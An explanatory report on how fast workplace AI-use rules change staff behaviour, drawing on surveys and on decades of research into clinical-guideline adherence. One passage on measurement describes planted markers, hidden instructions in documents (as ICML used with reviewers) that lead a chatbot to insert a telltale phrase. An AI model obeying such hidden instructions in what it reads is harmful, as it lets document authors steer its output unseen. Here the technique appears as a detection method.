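# How quickly organisational AI rules change what practitioners do

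## What are organisational AI rules, and how can a change in behaviour be measured?

An organisational AI rule is a written instruction from an organisation on whether, when and how its people may use artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Employers usually call theirs an "AI policy". Courts, academic journals, professional bodies and government departments issue similar rules for the people who work in or with them. Few such rules existed before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and code on request. Many workers began using it without asking permission, and organisations have since been trying to write rules for that use.

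A rule can sit on an intranet for years while daily work goes on as before, which organisation researchers call decoupling. This problem occurred with clinical guidelines (published recommendations on how to handle a given condition) long before it arose with AI rules, and efforts to solve it grew into implementation science, the study of how recommended practices become routine. Measuring how quickly an AI rule works requires first deciding which change counts as the rule working and how to observe it.

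### What the rules ask for

The strictest AI usage rule is a ban. Samsung barred generative AI tools from company devices in May 2023, after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. A list of approved tools is less strict. In June 2023 the administrators of the US House of Representatives told congressional offices that the only chatbot they could use was the paid version of ChatGPT.

Other rules let people choose their tool but limit what they type into it. In December 2023, senior judges in England and Wales told their colleagues not to enter any information into a public chatbot that was not already public. Employers have several versions of such rules. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, listed limits in its questionnaire that included a maximum confidentiality level for documents and a requirement to anonymise data first. It also listed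 two limits on who may use the tool, which restricted access to certain departments or to people who had completed training.

Some rules require people to check AI output. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted a filing with generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text against conventional legal sources. Disclosure rules allow AI use but require people to declare it, as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has asked of authors since 2023. Other rules promote AI use. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that using AI was a baseline expectation and that teams wanting to hire had to show why AI could not do the job.

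Real policies combine these kinds of rule. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and human-resources staff. It found that 55% of their organisations review or approve AI tools, 54% restrict the information staff may enter, and 41% keep AI out of certain functions or decisions. Only 43% train staff on the specific tools they have approved.

### How common they are, and who has heard of them

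SurveyMonkey (2026), a July poll for CNBC, is the newest broad survey of workers to ask about AI rules. In it, 55% of US workers reported no official AI policy at their employer, 34% said AI use was optional, 6% said it was required and 5% said it was prohibited. About 45% therefore reported a rule of some kind. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) gives the sample as 1,686 workers and students.

The SurveyMonkey sample may not represent American workers well, because its respondents were probably heavier AI users than the workforce at large. It put daily AI use at work at 29%, while Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a random sample of US employees, put it at 16% in August 2026. Question wording may explain some of the gap. Heavy users may well work in places that already have rules, and Gallup's random sample gave a lower figure for rules a year earlier. *AI Use at Work Has Nearly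 Doubled in Two Years* (Gallup, 2025) reported that 30% of employees had general guidelines or a formal policy, while 44% said their organisation had begun integrating AI. The current share of US workers who would report a rule is plausibly between 30% and 45%.

Employers give a much higher figure. In the Littler survey, 68% reported a formal policy, as did 79% of large employers. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since a law firm's survey of executives will not include many very small businesses. The representative figure for German firms with 20 or more employees is far lower. *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), from the digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 23% of 604 firms had rules in the summer of 2025, up from 15% a year before, and that another 31% firmly planned them.

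The rest of the difference comes from awareness, because a survey of workers measures only the policies they have noticed. The UK published its Generative AI Framework for HM Government in January 2024, and in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey across several countries, 8% of UK respondents said they knew of it. Some of them may have worked outside central government, the framework's main audience, so the figure may understate awareness among its intended readers. The survey also hints that people claim to know documents they have never opened. South African respondents reported the highest awareness, and said they knew of even the British framework and a piece of US legislation.

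*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews with 65 staff at a software company. Of these, 41 knew of no AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. Frequent users were hardly better informed, with 31 of the 36 heaviest users in the unaware or unclear groups. The paper does not establish whether a policy existed for all of them to know. The answer options also did not include knowing the policy and breaking it.

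Gallup found in the third quarter of 2025 that 26% of employees without managerial duties did not know whether their employer had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Leaders may therefore overestimate how many employees have read their organisation's AI rules.

### From a written rule to changed conduct

Several steps separate a written rule from a change in what practitioners do, and the rule can fail at any of them. The organisation has to issue the rule. Practitioners have to know about it, understand what it requires, accept it, and have the time and tools to follow it. They then have to follow it, and still be following it a year later.

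Practitioners are unclear about AI rules more often than rule-writers tend to expect. In a Thomson Reuters survey of more than 1,500 legal, tax, accounting and compliance professionals, about 40% had received contradictory directions on AI from clients and their own leadership (Runyon, 2026, *AI use and employee experience*). Practitioners can also reject a rule that encourages use. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* found that 43% of non-users in US organisations that supply AI tools are ethically opposed to using them. An order to use only company tools is impractical where the company has none, and in Bitkom's 2025 survey only 26% of German firms gave staff access to generative AI.

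Because each step loses people, the losses multiply. Take an invented example. Suppose 40% of workers have a rule, 80% of those know of it, 70% of those understand it, and 60% of those follow it:

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.134

About 13% of all workers are following a rule, although no single step looks disastrous. The 60% includes acceptance and feasibility. If a quarter of the followers lapse within a year, the 13% falls to 10%.

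The same imaginary workforce also yields four different "compliance rates", depending on whom the surveyor counts:

| Share following the rule, out of | Result |
|---|---|
| all workers | 13% |
| workers who have a rule | 34% |
| workers who know of their rule | 42% |
| workers who know and understand it | 60% |

All four percentages are correct, but a headline that gives one without its denominator is close to useless. Comparing one study's 60% with another's 34% would suggest a difference in conduct where there is none. The chain also shows that giving every worker a rule would help more than improving obedience. If every worker had a rule and the other shares stayed the same, the total would rise to 34%, whereas perfect obedience among workers who already understand their rule would raise it only to 22%.

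Multiplying the percentages for each step is valid only if each percentage refers to the people who completed the previous step. Percentages from unrelated surveys do not meet this condition. Some controls also skip steps. For example, blocking a website changes what staff do on the firm's network whether or not they have read the policy.

### Four different lags

"How long does a rule take to work?" has at least four answers, because the clock can start and stop at different events.

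The easiest lag to measure is the one between a new tool and a rule about it. Littler (2024) found that 10% of US employers had a generative AI policy in 2023 and 44% in 2024. Its 2025 survey found 38% with a specific policy and another 13% with guidelines, and its 2026 survey found 68% with a formal policy. The 2025 dip is almost certainly due to a change of sample and question, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they indicate that the share of these employers with a written rule reached half roughly two and a half to three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. German firms were well behind, at 23% after more than two and a half years. Tools tend to arrive before rules. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries and found that organisations commonly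 provide access to tools but less often provide training or clear policies.

The lag from rule to awareness is the time between issuing a rule and a specified share of staff knowing it exists. It depends mostly on what the organisation does after publishing the rule. If the organisation only posts a document, which implementation researchers call passive dissemination, awareness may never reach that share.

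People usually have in mind the lag from awareness to adherence. Adherence is the share of people who follow the rule, or of occasions on which it is followed. Measuring the lag therefore requires a target level, such as half of staff complying. If adherence stalls at 40%, it never reaches that target and there is no lag to measure.

A rule's effect also fades as people forget it, newcomers join who never saw the announcement, and the tools it names go out of date. Some of this loss comes early. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Policies Aren't Retained During Onboarding, Survey Says* that more than one in ten employees who received an AI policy when they joined a firm had retained little or none of it.

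### Use is not compliance

Most available statistics measure adoption, the share of people who use AI tools, regardless of the rules they work under. In March 2026 about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), and Gallup's August figure for use at least a few times a year was 53%. Neither figure can be used to judge adherence without knowing what the rule was. Adoption counts as adherence where a rule requires AI use and as a violation where a rule bans it. Where a rule requires disclosure or checking, adoption and adherence are separate, because a heavy user may declare and check everything and an occasional user nothing.

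Adherence can also be high before a rule exists. If 53% of employees use AI, the other 47% would already be complying with a total ban before their employer issued it. The rule's effect is the change from that starting point, ideally compared with the change over the same months in similar workplaces that issued no rule. Few studies of AI rules have both a baseline measurement and a comparison group.

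Confusing how often people use AI with whether they follow the rules can lead to badly wrong conclusions about policy. Kemp's study of 23,717 US employees found that, where employers supply AI tools, 68% of those who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies used AI frequently, against 47% of the rest. This is good evidence that clear rules and heavy use go together. Clear policies may reassure people, or firms with many users may write clearer policies. The figures do not show whether anyone in either group followed the policy.

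### Ways of observing conduct

The easiest way to measure a change in behaviour is to ask people. Self-report works tolerably well for adoption, although researchers have not agreed on a standard question. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared answers from a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of enterprises using AI in the same industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 industry-country combinations. Adherence to rules has no comparable outside check, and people have reasons to misreport it. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, run with the accounting firm KPMG in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they hide their AI use and present AI-generated work as their own, and almost half admitted to breaking company policy. Self-report will usually overstate adherence, because some people won't admit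 to breaking a rule and others don't know the rule.

Careful survey questions can help a little to separate misunderstanding of a rule from defiance of it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) showed freelance workers a client's AI policy and asked separately how they read it, how they would really use AI under it, and whether particular uses were allowed. However, what people say they would do is not evidence of what they actually do. Changes in a survey's wording can also be mistaken for real changes. Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question on employers' AI adoption in late 2025, and warns that later results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

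Usage logs record what passes through an organisation's own accounts, devices and network. They do not depend on staff's memory or honesty, but they miss whatever happens on a personal phone or a private account. This is shadow AI, the use of tools the employer has not approved or does not know about. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of professionals use such tools in ways their organisation cannot see. The error is worst after a ban, when the logs seem most useful, because logged use may collapse whether staff have stopped or have moved to their phones. Logs are also a poor measure of quality, since they can show that a lawyer opened a chatbot but rarely whether the lawyer checked the citations.

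Statistical detection looks for traces of AI in finished text, such as words and phrasings that chatbots favour. It makes mistakes in both directions, and these matter far more for individuals than for groups. Another invented example: a detector catches 80% of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and 50 reports in 1,000 break a ban. The detector flags 40 of the guilty and 19 of the 950 innocent, so nearly a third of the people accused did nothing wrong. Yet the same detector can estimate the overall rate quite well. If *q* is the share of reports flagged, *s* the share of AI text it catches and *f* the share of human text it wrongly flags, then

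true share = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05

which is the right answer. The catch is that *s* and *f* have to be known and stay put, and they drift as new models appear and as people learn to edit out the telltale words. Detection also finds AI text, not breaches. Where the rule allows AI for polishing and forbids it for drafting, the detector may not be able to tell one from the other.

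Planted markers come closest to detecting AI use directly. Someone hides an instruction in a document where a human reader will not notice it, such as a request to include an unusual phrase. If a practitioner gives the document to a chatbot, the phrase may appear in the work they return, as it did when the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, hid markers in papers they sent to reviewers. False accusations are rare because people seldom write the chosen phrase by chance. Missed cases are common because some models ignore the instruction, some users delete the phrase, and anyone who pastes in only part of the document may leave the instruction out. The number of markers found is therefore a minimum estimate of AI use, and it probably misses more cases each time the method is used, because people learn to look for the markers.

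## How long have written guidelines taken to change medical practice?

Medicine has the best evidence on how fast written recommendations change professional conduct, because it has spent decades issuing them and then checking practitioners' records. The best-known number in implementation science is the 17 years that research evidence supposedly takes to reach clinical practice. That estimate is about 25 years old and covers a much longer process than the adoption of a written rule, so it doesn't show how long an AI policy takes to change practice.

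### Where the 17 years come from

The 17-year figure comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), a six-page review that added together the delays separate studies had found at different stages. One of those studies, for example, measured how long experts took to recommend a heart-attack treatment after trials had shown it worked.

The same review contains a second calculation that bears more directly on what practitioners do. For each of nine procedures, Balas and Boren found a landmark trial and a recent figure for the share of eligible patients who received the procedure. They assumed that use was zero when the trial was published and rose in a straight line, so dividing the rate of use by the years elapsed gives the yearly increase. The table shows the result for each procedure, with the period ending on the date of the document that supplied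 the usage figure.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Use (year reported) | Points gained a year | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Eye examination in diabetes | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
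| Foot care in diabetes | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |
| Beta blockers after heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |

The nine speeds average 3.2 percentage points a year, which is the figure Balas and Boren report. The rest is simple:

50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years from the landmark trial to 50% use

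15.6 − 6.3 = 9.3 years from reviews and textbooks to 50% use

The 6.3 years is their minimum estimate of how long evidence takes to reach reviews, papers and textbooks.

The time people take to start following an AI rule their employer has already issued resembles the 9.3-year stage. The 6.3-year stage is more like the lag between a new tool and a rule about it, which was roughly three years for half of Littler's US employers.

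However, Balas and Boren calculated the 9.3 years by subtraction and did not follow any recommendation from the textbook to the ward. The 15.6-year average comes from averaging the nine speeds, whereas averaging the nine times in the last column gives about 20 years. The slowest procedure in the table would need more than five times as long as the fastest, so the mean is little help in forecasting how long a particular rule would take.

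### Objections to the figure

The number spread quickly, but without its original definition. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001), an influential report on American health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years and counted it from the discovery of a better treatment.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, searched for studies that had measured delays between medical research and its use. They found 23 papers, few of them comparable. Some researchers had measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others the time from a drug's first synthesis to its regulatory approval. Only Balas and Boren measured the delay as far as use in practice. They reached 17 years by adding up delays from component studies, but Morris and colleagues found that one of those studies had reported a range of 6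 to 13 years. Using the whole range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, although they timed different stretches of the process. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement is partly an artefact, because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits the lag that researchers can detect. The lags also vary widely. Research papers cited in British clinical guidelines had a median age of 8 years, with a range of 0 to 49.

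The most useful observation for AI rules is that researchers often ignore the delay between publishing a guideline and changing practice, which would make published estimates of the lag too short. Some clinicians also take up a treatment before any guideline recommends it, which would make the estimates too long.

In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) want their colleagues to stop using the 17-year figure. They found 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren, 77 of them for that figure. They object that the lags in the original paper vary much more than the single figure suggests, depending on the specialty and on what counts as reaching practice. They add that evidence from before smartphones and social media has little relevance today, that nobody has established how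 fast implementation ought to be, and that the field now has better stories to tell about its work.

The complaint about the 17-year slogan is fair, although later authors did not invent it, since Balas and Boren did write that evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach practice. The objection that the figure is old is weaker than it looks. Phones and social media have certainly shortened the time it takes to hear about a recommendation. But in 2021, clinicians in at least one large sector still followed written recommendations only about half the time, so hearing about recommendations sooner has not by itself led clinicians to follow them sooner.

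The right pace of change matters more for AI than Thomson and colleagues had reason to consider. They mention ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors gave for COVID-19 without good evidence that it worked. A badly drafted AI rule could likewise do more harm if everyone obeyed it within a month than if people ignored it while it was being fixed.

### How often clinicians follow guidelines that already exist

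Researchers have measured how often clinicians follow guidelines far better than how long guidelines take to change practice. In the usual study, a panel of experts turns guidelines into several hundred yes-or-no indicators (such as "patients hospitalised with asthma received steroids"), nurses read patients' medical records, and the researchers count how often eligible patients received the recommended care.

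*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) measured how much recommended care 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas had received, using 439 indicators for 30 conditions and preventive care. They had received 54.9% of it. *CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) used a similar method on 1,154 Australian adults and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 encounters in 2009 and 2010. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) checked the records of 294 residents in 25 care homes for March to May 2021, and the figure was 53.2%.

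The averages of 55%, 57% and 53% come from different countries, settings and sets of indicators, and each covers a wide range, so they don't establish a universal rate. In the American study, patients with cataracts received 78.7% of recommended care and those with alcohol dependence 10.5%. Australian adults with coronary artery disease received appropriate care at 90% of encounters. Results for a single measure can also differ widely between studies. Only 24% of the American patients with diabetes had the recommended blood-sugar tests, compared with 75% of the Australian ones a decade later.

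Measured adherence varies with the recommendations researchers choose. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* reports that older and disabled Americans received recommended care at 72.1% of 89,076 opportunities between 2001 and 2008. In *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline*, Fetz, Bieler and colleagues (2026) studied 141,073 severely injured patients and rated adherence as acceptable (80–90%) for most of the nine recommendations they could check. Those nine, out of 80 strong recommendations, were the ones a registry happened to record, and trauma teams follow rehearsed procedures, so they are probably among the easier recommendations to follow.

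These studies have two weaknesses that bias the results in opposite directions. First, nurses reading the records could count only what somebody had written down. Among elderly patients in the American study, 15% had a flu vaccination on file, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues corrected that item using patients' own reports, and they think their total might have been as much as 10 points higher under another method. Second, clinicians could refuse to take part. In the 2012 Australian study, only 44% of the providers approached opened their records, and those who refused may well have provided worse care.

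Adherence depended heavily on the type of care. American patients received 68.6% of recommended medication and 18.3% of recommended counselling, such as advice to stop smoking. Counselling takes time and is often not recorded, so some of the 50-point gap reflects missing records, but probably not all of it. Australian clinicians used recommended risk-scoring tools 1% of the times they were called for. An AI rule that requires people to check output or fill in a declaration is more like counselling or risk scoring than prescribing.

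Clinicians also did much better at avoiding inappropriate care than at providing recommended care. In the American data, patients missed 46.3% of recommended care, while 11.3% received care that was not recommended and potentially harmful. A prohibition starts with an advantage because some people already comply with it. If half the staff have never used AI tools, for example, half already comply with a ban on them.

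Gaps between guidelines and practice do not close with time alone. In *Trends in publications regarding evidence-practice gaps*, Evensen, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues (2010) examined nine guidelines widely accepted by doctors, including mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack. For each, researchers had documented before 1998 that practice fell short of the guideline, and others documented the same problem after 2007. In the ten years between, 1,151 publications discussed the nine gaps, but only 28 reported a well-designed test of how to change what clinicians or health systems did.

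Clinicians also drop off at different steps for different recommendations, as practitioners do between the issuing of an AI rule and compliance with it. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports a median self-reported adherence of 36%. It describes clinicians adopting recommendations about drugs but then failing to keep to them, and knowing of more general advice on managing a condition but disagreeing with it.

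### Fast changes and slow ones

On 16 June 2020 the organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among other patients on oxygen. The National Health Service made it standard treatment the same day. The ISARIC consortium was tracking patients in hospitals across the UK, and the share of its patients on oxygen who received a steroid rose from 27.5% in the week before the announcement to 75–80% by January 2021. That rise of about 50 points in seven months was more than twenty times the pace that Balas and Boren calculated.

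Use of a treatment can also fall quickly. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women past menopause, stopped its test of combined oestrogen and progestin early. The women taking it had more breast cancer, heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. American doctors had been writing about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the pill in the trial, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen and was not part of the halted test, fell by 33%.

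The rapid change had a drawback, because later analyses found a more favourable balance of risks for women who start treatment close to menopause. Some women at that stage had presumably stopped treatment or never started it because of the 2002 headlines.

Bowel cancer surveillance is at the other extreme. Australian guidelines published in 1999 set intervals for follow-up colonoscopies. *Improving adherence to colorectal cancer surveillance guidelines* reports that adherence rose only from 20% to 23% in the two years or so after publication. Most of the non-adherence came from patients having the examination too early. In a later trial, when the guidelines were more than ten years old, 29% of respondents were following them, while 49% were following the revised version released in late 2011. The most likely explanation is that the revised recommendations were closer to what doctors had been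 doing for twenty years. An organisation can therefore raise its compliance rate by twenty points without anyone changing what they do, and an employer that replaces an AI ban with a permissive policy should expect this.

Blood transfusion falls somewhere in between. In May 2016 the Swiss Society of General Internal Medicine advised doctors not to transfuse red blood cells until a patient's haemoglobin was quite low. In *Differential impact of transfusion guidelines on blood transfusion practices*, Balafas, Gagliano and colleagues (2023) analysed 14,715 transfusion episodes in four Swiss hospitals between 2014 and 2021. They counted a transfusion as inappropriate if haemoglobin was at least 70 grams a litre, or at least 80 for patients with significant heart disease. The inappropriate share fell from 52% in the period up to March 2017 to 35% from October 2017.

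That is a respectable fall, and the turning point came 10 to 17 months after the guideline, but it is much less clear that the guideline caused it. Most of the change came from the medical wards, where the hospitals had publicised the advice. Oncology wards did not change significantly, and in surgery inappropriate transfusions had been falling steadily since the start of the data. In the medical ward that contributed most, the decline began in 2014, two years before the guideline, and the head of that ward had helped to write the guideline. Balafas and colleagues even suggest that guidelines follow changes in practice more than they cause them. In January 2021 the hospitals introduced a programme with clear thresholds and a decision tool, and between April 2021 and March 2023, 19% of transfusions were inappropriate.

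Doctors only had to start prescribing dexamethasone, which was already on the shelf, or stop prescribing hormone therapy. In both cases, the benefit was large and easy to state, and everyone heard the news, including patients, who could raise it with their doctors. Doctors also gave up nothing by complying.

Beta blockers after a heart attack are a useful check on this list. They are pills that reduce the long-term risk of death by 23%, and doctors lose nothing by prescribing them. Yet in one set of data, use stood at 61.9% fifteen years after the landmark trial, and McGlynn and colleagues found that only 45% of their heart-attack patients received them. A simple act and a clear benefit are evidently not enough for quick adoption. Beta blockers probably lacked salience, because doctors in 1982 were not waiting for a result as they were in June 2020. Hormone therapy also suggests that salience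 matters. In 1998 an earlier trial, HERS, found that the same combination did not protect women with heart disease, but prescriptions stayed high for four more years, until a later result made the front pages.

These two cases were chosen because they were fast, so their common features only suggest a hypothesis about what makes change fast. The hypothesis is not encouraging for AI rules. Keeping client data out of a public chatbot is simple, but practitioners don't see the leaks this prevents, and those who comply immediately lose a convenient tool.

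### What publication achieves without anything else

Most organisations begin with passive dissemination, such as posting the rule and sending an email. Cochrane, a network that pools the results of health-care trials, has reviewed the effect of printed educational materials, such as guidelines and leaflets, sent to health professionals. The median improvement in practice over doing nothing was 2 percentage points in the 2012 version of the review and about 4 in the 2020 update.

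A four-point gain is roughly what Balas and Boren's procedures achieved in fifteen months without any special effort. But passive methods, such as sending an email, cost almost nothing, and in a firm of 10,000 people that gain is 400 people. *Barriers and Strategies in Guideline Implementation* (Fischer, Lange and colleagues, 2016), a review of 69 articles, concludes that active methods work better but that passive ones should not be dismissed, because they are cheap and feasible and may still help.

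Occasionally publication seems to be enough to change practice. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* reports a survey in which 76% of respondents said they regularly used a head-injury guideline for children that had only been circulated. The guideline had no Scandinavian rival and had appeared in the most widely read national journal and on the website that Swedish doctors use most. The 76% is self-reported, and people who used the guideline may have been more likely to answer. A more reliable figure is that 55% of Swedish hospitals based their local instructions on it at least in part. The equivalent for an AI rule would be a single policy, with no competing instructions from clients or departments, in the place where people already look things up.

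Changing a guideline's format can have little effect on adherence. *Adherence to smartphone-delivered antimicrobial prescribing guidelines in hospitals in Lao PDR* describes a trial that moved hospitals in stages from a paper guideline to an app and added training in careful antibiotic use. Outpatient prescriptions fully matched the guideline 21.7% of the time with paper and 23.0% with the app.

Reminders generally change practice more than documents do, and so does audit and feedback, in which clinicians see their own record compared with the standard. A later section covers the size of the difference.

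### FAST, a framework for speed

In 2022 Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues published the Framework to Assess Speed of Translation, or FAST. Implementation researchers had long measured how many people adopt a practice and how faithfully they carry it out. FAST adds speed as a separate outcome. To measure it, a researcher has to define the events that mark the start and end of the period, and the 17-year figure went wrong at this step.

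The framework also covers the conditions that make implementation quicker or slower. In Thomson and colleagues' summary, these include the political environment, the organisation's readiness, the capacity of the surrounding system and the nature of the practice itself. Implementation is more likely to be quick when the practice carries little risk and has strong evidence behind it, or when the organisation is ready and people have already built trust. Building trust and finding respected local advocates takes time. Thomson and colleagues also allow for "strategic delay", a pause in which an organisation clarifies and adapts a practice before continuing.

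Dexamethasone scores well on nearly all of these conditions because the evidence was strong, doctors had used the drug for decades, and hospitals had already organised themselves around the disease. A rule that people must check every AI-generated citation scores worse. The risk is low, but an employer can seldom point to a trial showing that checking is worthwhile, and staff may have no time set aside for it. FAST has no weights or equation, so an employer cannot use it to calculate how many months a change will take. It is more useful for finding out which condition is missing before a rule is launched.

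### Where the comparison with AI rules breaks down

Most medical guidelines recommend doing something, whereas most AI rules restrict the use of a tool people like. A doctor who ignores a vaccination guideline has usually forgotten or run out of time, but an analyst who pastes a confidential report into a chatbot wants the summary. The closest medical parallels are therefore guidelines that call for restraint, such as those on transfusion thresholds, colonoscopy intervals and hormone therapy. Research on persuading clinicians to abandon low-value care is more relevant than research on vaccination. Even these parallels are loose, because withholding a transfusion saves a doctor work, while giving up a chatbot makes more work for an employee.

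Balafas and colleagues distinguish guidelines, which allow exceptions for particular patients, from policies, which people must follow in virtually all cases. A medical society writes guidelines for thousands of doctors who work for somebody else, whereas an employer can make its own staff open a policy and can block a website. For these reasons, an AI rule should reach half its audience in much less than 9.3 years. The number of instructions matters too. The 2016 German trauma guideline alone contains 307 recommendations, far more than any AI policy.

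Clinical guidelines come with evidence that following them helps, which most AI rules lack. Doctors who disagree with a recommendation can read the trial behind it. Few employers have tested whether their limits on AI prevent errors or leaks, so staff have to take the benefit on trust. Office work also leaves no equivalent of a medical record, so nobody can later look up whether someone checked a paragraph.

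AI tools also keep changing. A haemoglobin of 70 grams a litre meant the same in 2021 as in 2016, so a transfusion rule could still be right when doctors finally followed it. A chatbot version named in a 2023 rule may no longer be in use by the time half the staff comply.

Even in medicine, a rule that specifies a tool can go out of step with good practice. The German guideline tells emergency crews to put a breathing tube into the windpipe of patients who have almost stopped breathing. Fetz and colleagues found that crews did so for 98.2% of such patients in 2011 and 92.7% in 2022. Some crews were instead using a simpler device that sits above the windpipe. Counting both devices, 98.1% of these patients between 2015 and 2022 had their airway secured. An employer that measures adherence to an AI rule by counting use of the approved tool can likewise mistake a change of tool for slipping standards,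 and will do so more often because its staff get new tools every few months.

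## What do workers do after their employer issues AI rules?

Workers whose employers encourage them to use AI do so much more than other workers, and those whose employers ban it use it much less. It is harder to say how much of the difference the rules cause, because researchers have mostly had to ask workers what their employer's rule is and what they do, often only once. Researchers who study clinical guidelines can instead use patients' records from before and after publication.

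### Use is highest where employers encourage it

The strongest study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as software development, teaching, accounting and legal work. In November and December 2024, it invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that the national statistics office can use to reach every resident. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces gave usable answers. The 22% response rate would normally be a concern, but government registers showed that the people who answered resembled those who did not. The study also randomly varied the size of a lottery prize for taking part, and the extra people who responded to bigger prizes gave much the same answers.

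The questionnaire gave workers five descriptions of their employer's policy on chatbots. About 43% said their employer allowed and encouraged them, 21% that it allowed them without encouragement, and 6% that it did not allow them. Another 13% reported no policy and 18% did not know. Workers also reported whether their employer had its own chatbot and whether they had taken an employer-arranged course. The table compares workers of the same occupation and sex, and of similar age and experience.

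| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% |
| Own chatbot only | 57% | 8% |
| Training only | 69% | 9% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Where employers provided chatbots or training, more workers tried the tools, but hardly any more used them daily. Where employers encouraged use, which costs them almost nothing, daily use was 11 percentage points higher. Where employers did all three, it was 21 points higher, although the separate differences add up to only 14. The extra seven points may come from the combination, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which part of it is responsible.

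Where the rule is to use AI, the table also shows how many workers followed it. Among workers who received encouragement alone, 76% had tried a chatbot at least once, which is the loosest standard of compliance. 18% used one daily, which is closer to what Shopify's chief executive asked of his staff.

The "none of the three" group includes workers whose employers allowed chatbots without promoting them, said nothing about them, or banned them. The table's 35-point gap is between encouragement and this mixed group, so the gap between encouragement and permission alone is probably smaller.

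### Bans go with less use but do not end it

In the same Danish survey, workers under a ban were about a third as likely as other workers to have used a chatbot at work. Since 60% of all respondents had used one, about 20% of workers under a ban must have done so.

That 20% is a poor measure of disobedience because the question covered the whole period since ChatGPT appeared. Someone who tried ChatGPT in February 2023 and stopped when a ban arrived in May still counts as a user, so a ban cannot lower the figure among people who had already tried the tools. About 40% of workers in these occupations had used ChatGPT for work by the end of 2023. If workplaces with bans had reached that level, their figure could not have been 20% a year later. Either the bans came before most staff had tried a chatbot, employers banned chatbots where few staff wanted them, or some users did not report their use.

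*The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports the economists' previous survey, which ran from November 2023 to January 2024. The survey asked workers which of their job tasks ChatGPT could do in half the time and whether they intended to use it for them. In more than half of these cases, the workers did not intend to. The most common reason was that they needed training (43%), followed by employer restrictions (35%). Restrictions were more likely to stop people in jobs that handle sensitive information, such as financial advice and legal work. Restrictions therefore hold back some workers who expect ChatGPT to save them time, although the figures are based on stated intentions.

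Women seem to obey bans more than men do. Danish women were less likely overall than men in the same occupation to use chatbots. Under a ban, use was only a third as high, but the gap in percentage points was still about 80% as large, so it was wider relative to use. A survey experiment with 514 Norwegian university students, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, also found women more sensitive to bans on ChatGPT.

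### The American panel

In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup Workforce Panel surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after adjustment for demographics and other workplace ratings. The standard error is 1.2 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also large relative to the overall rate of frequent use, which was a little over 27% in early 2026.

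Most of the growth in frequent AI use after 2024 came from occasional users becoming frequent users. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users was making this change. If rules contributed, they probably did more to increase use among people who already used AI than to get others to start.

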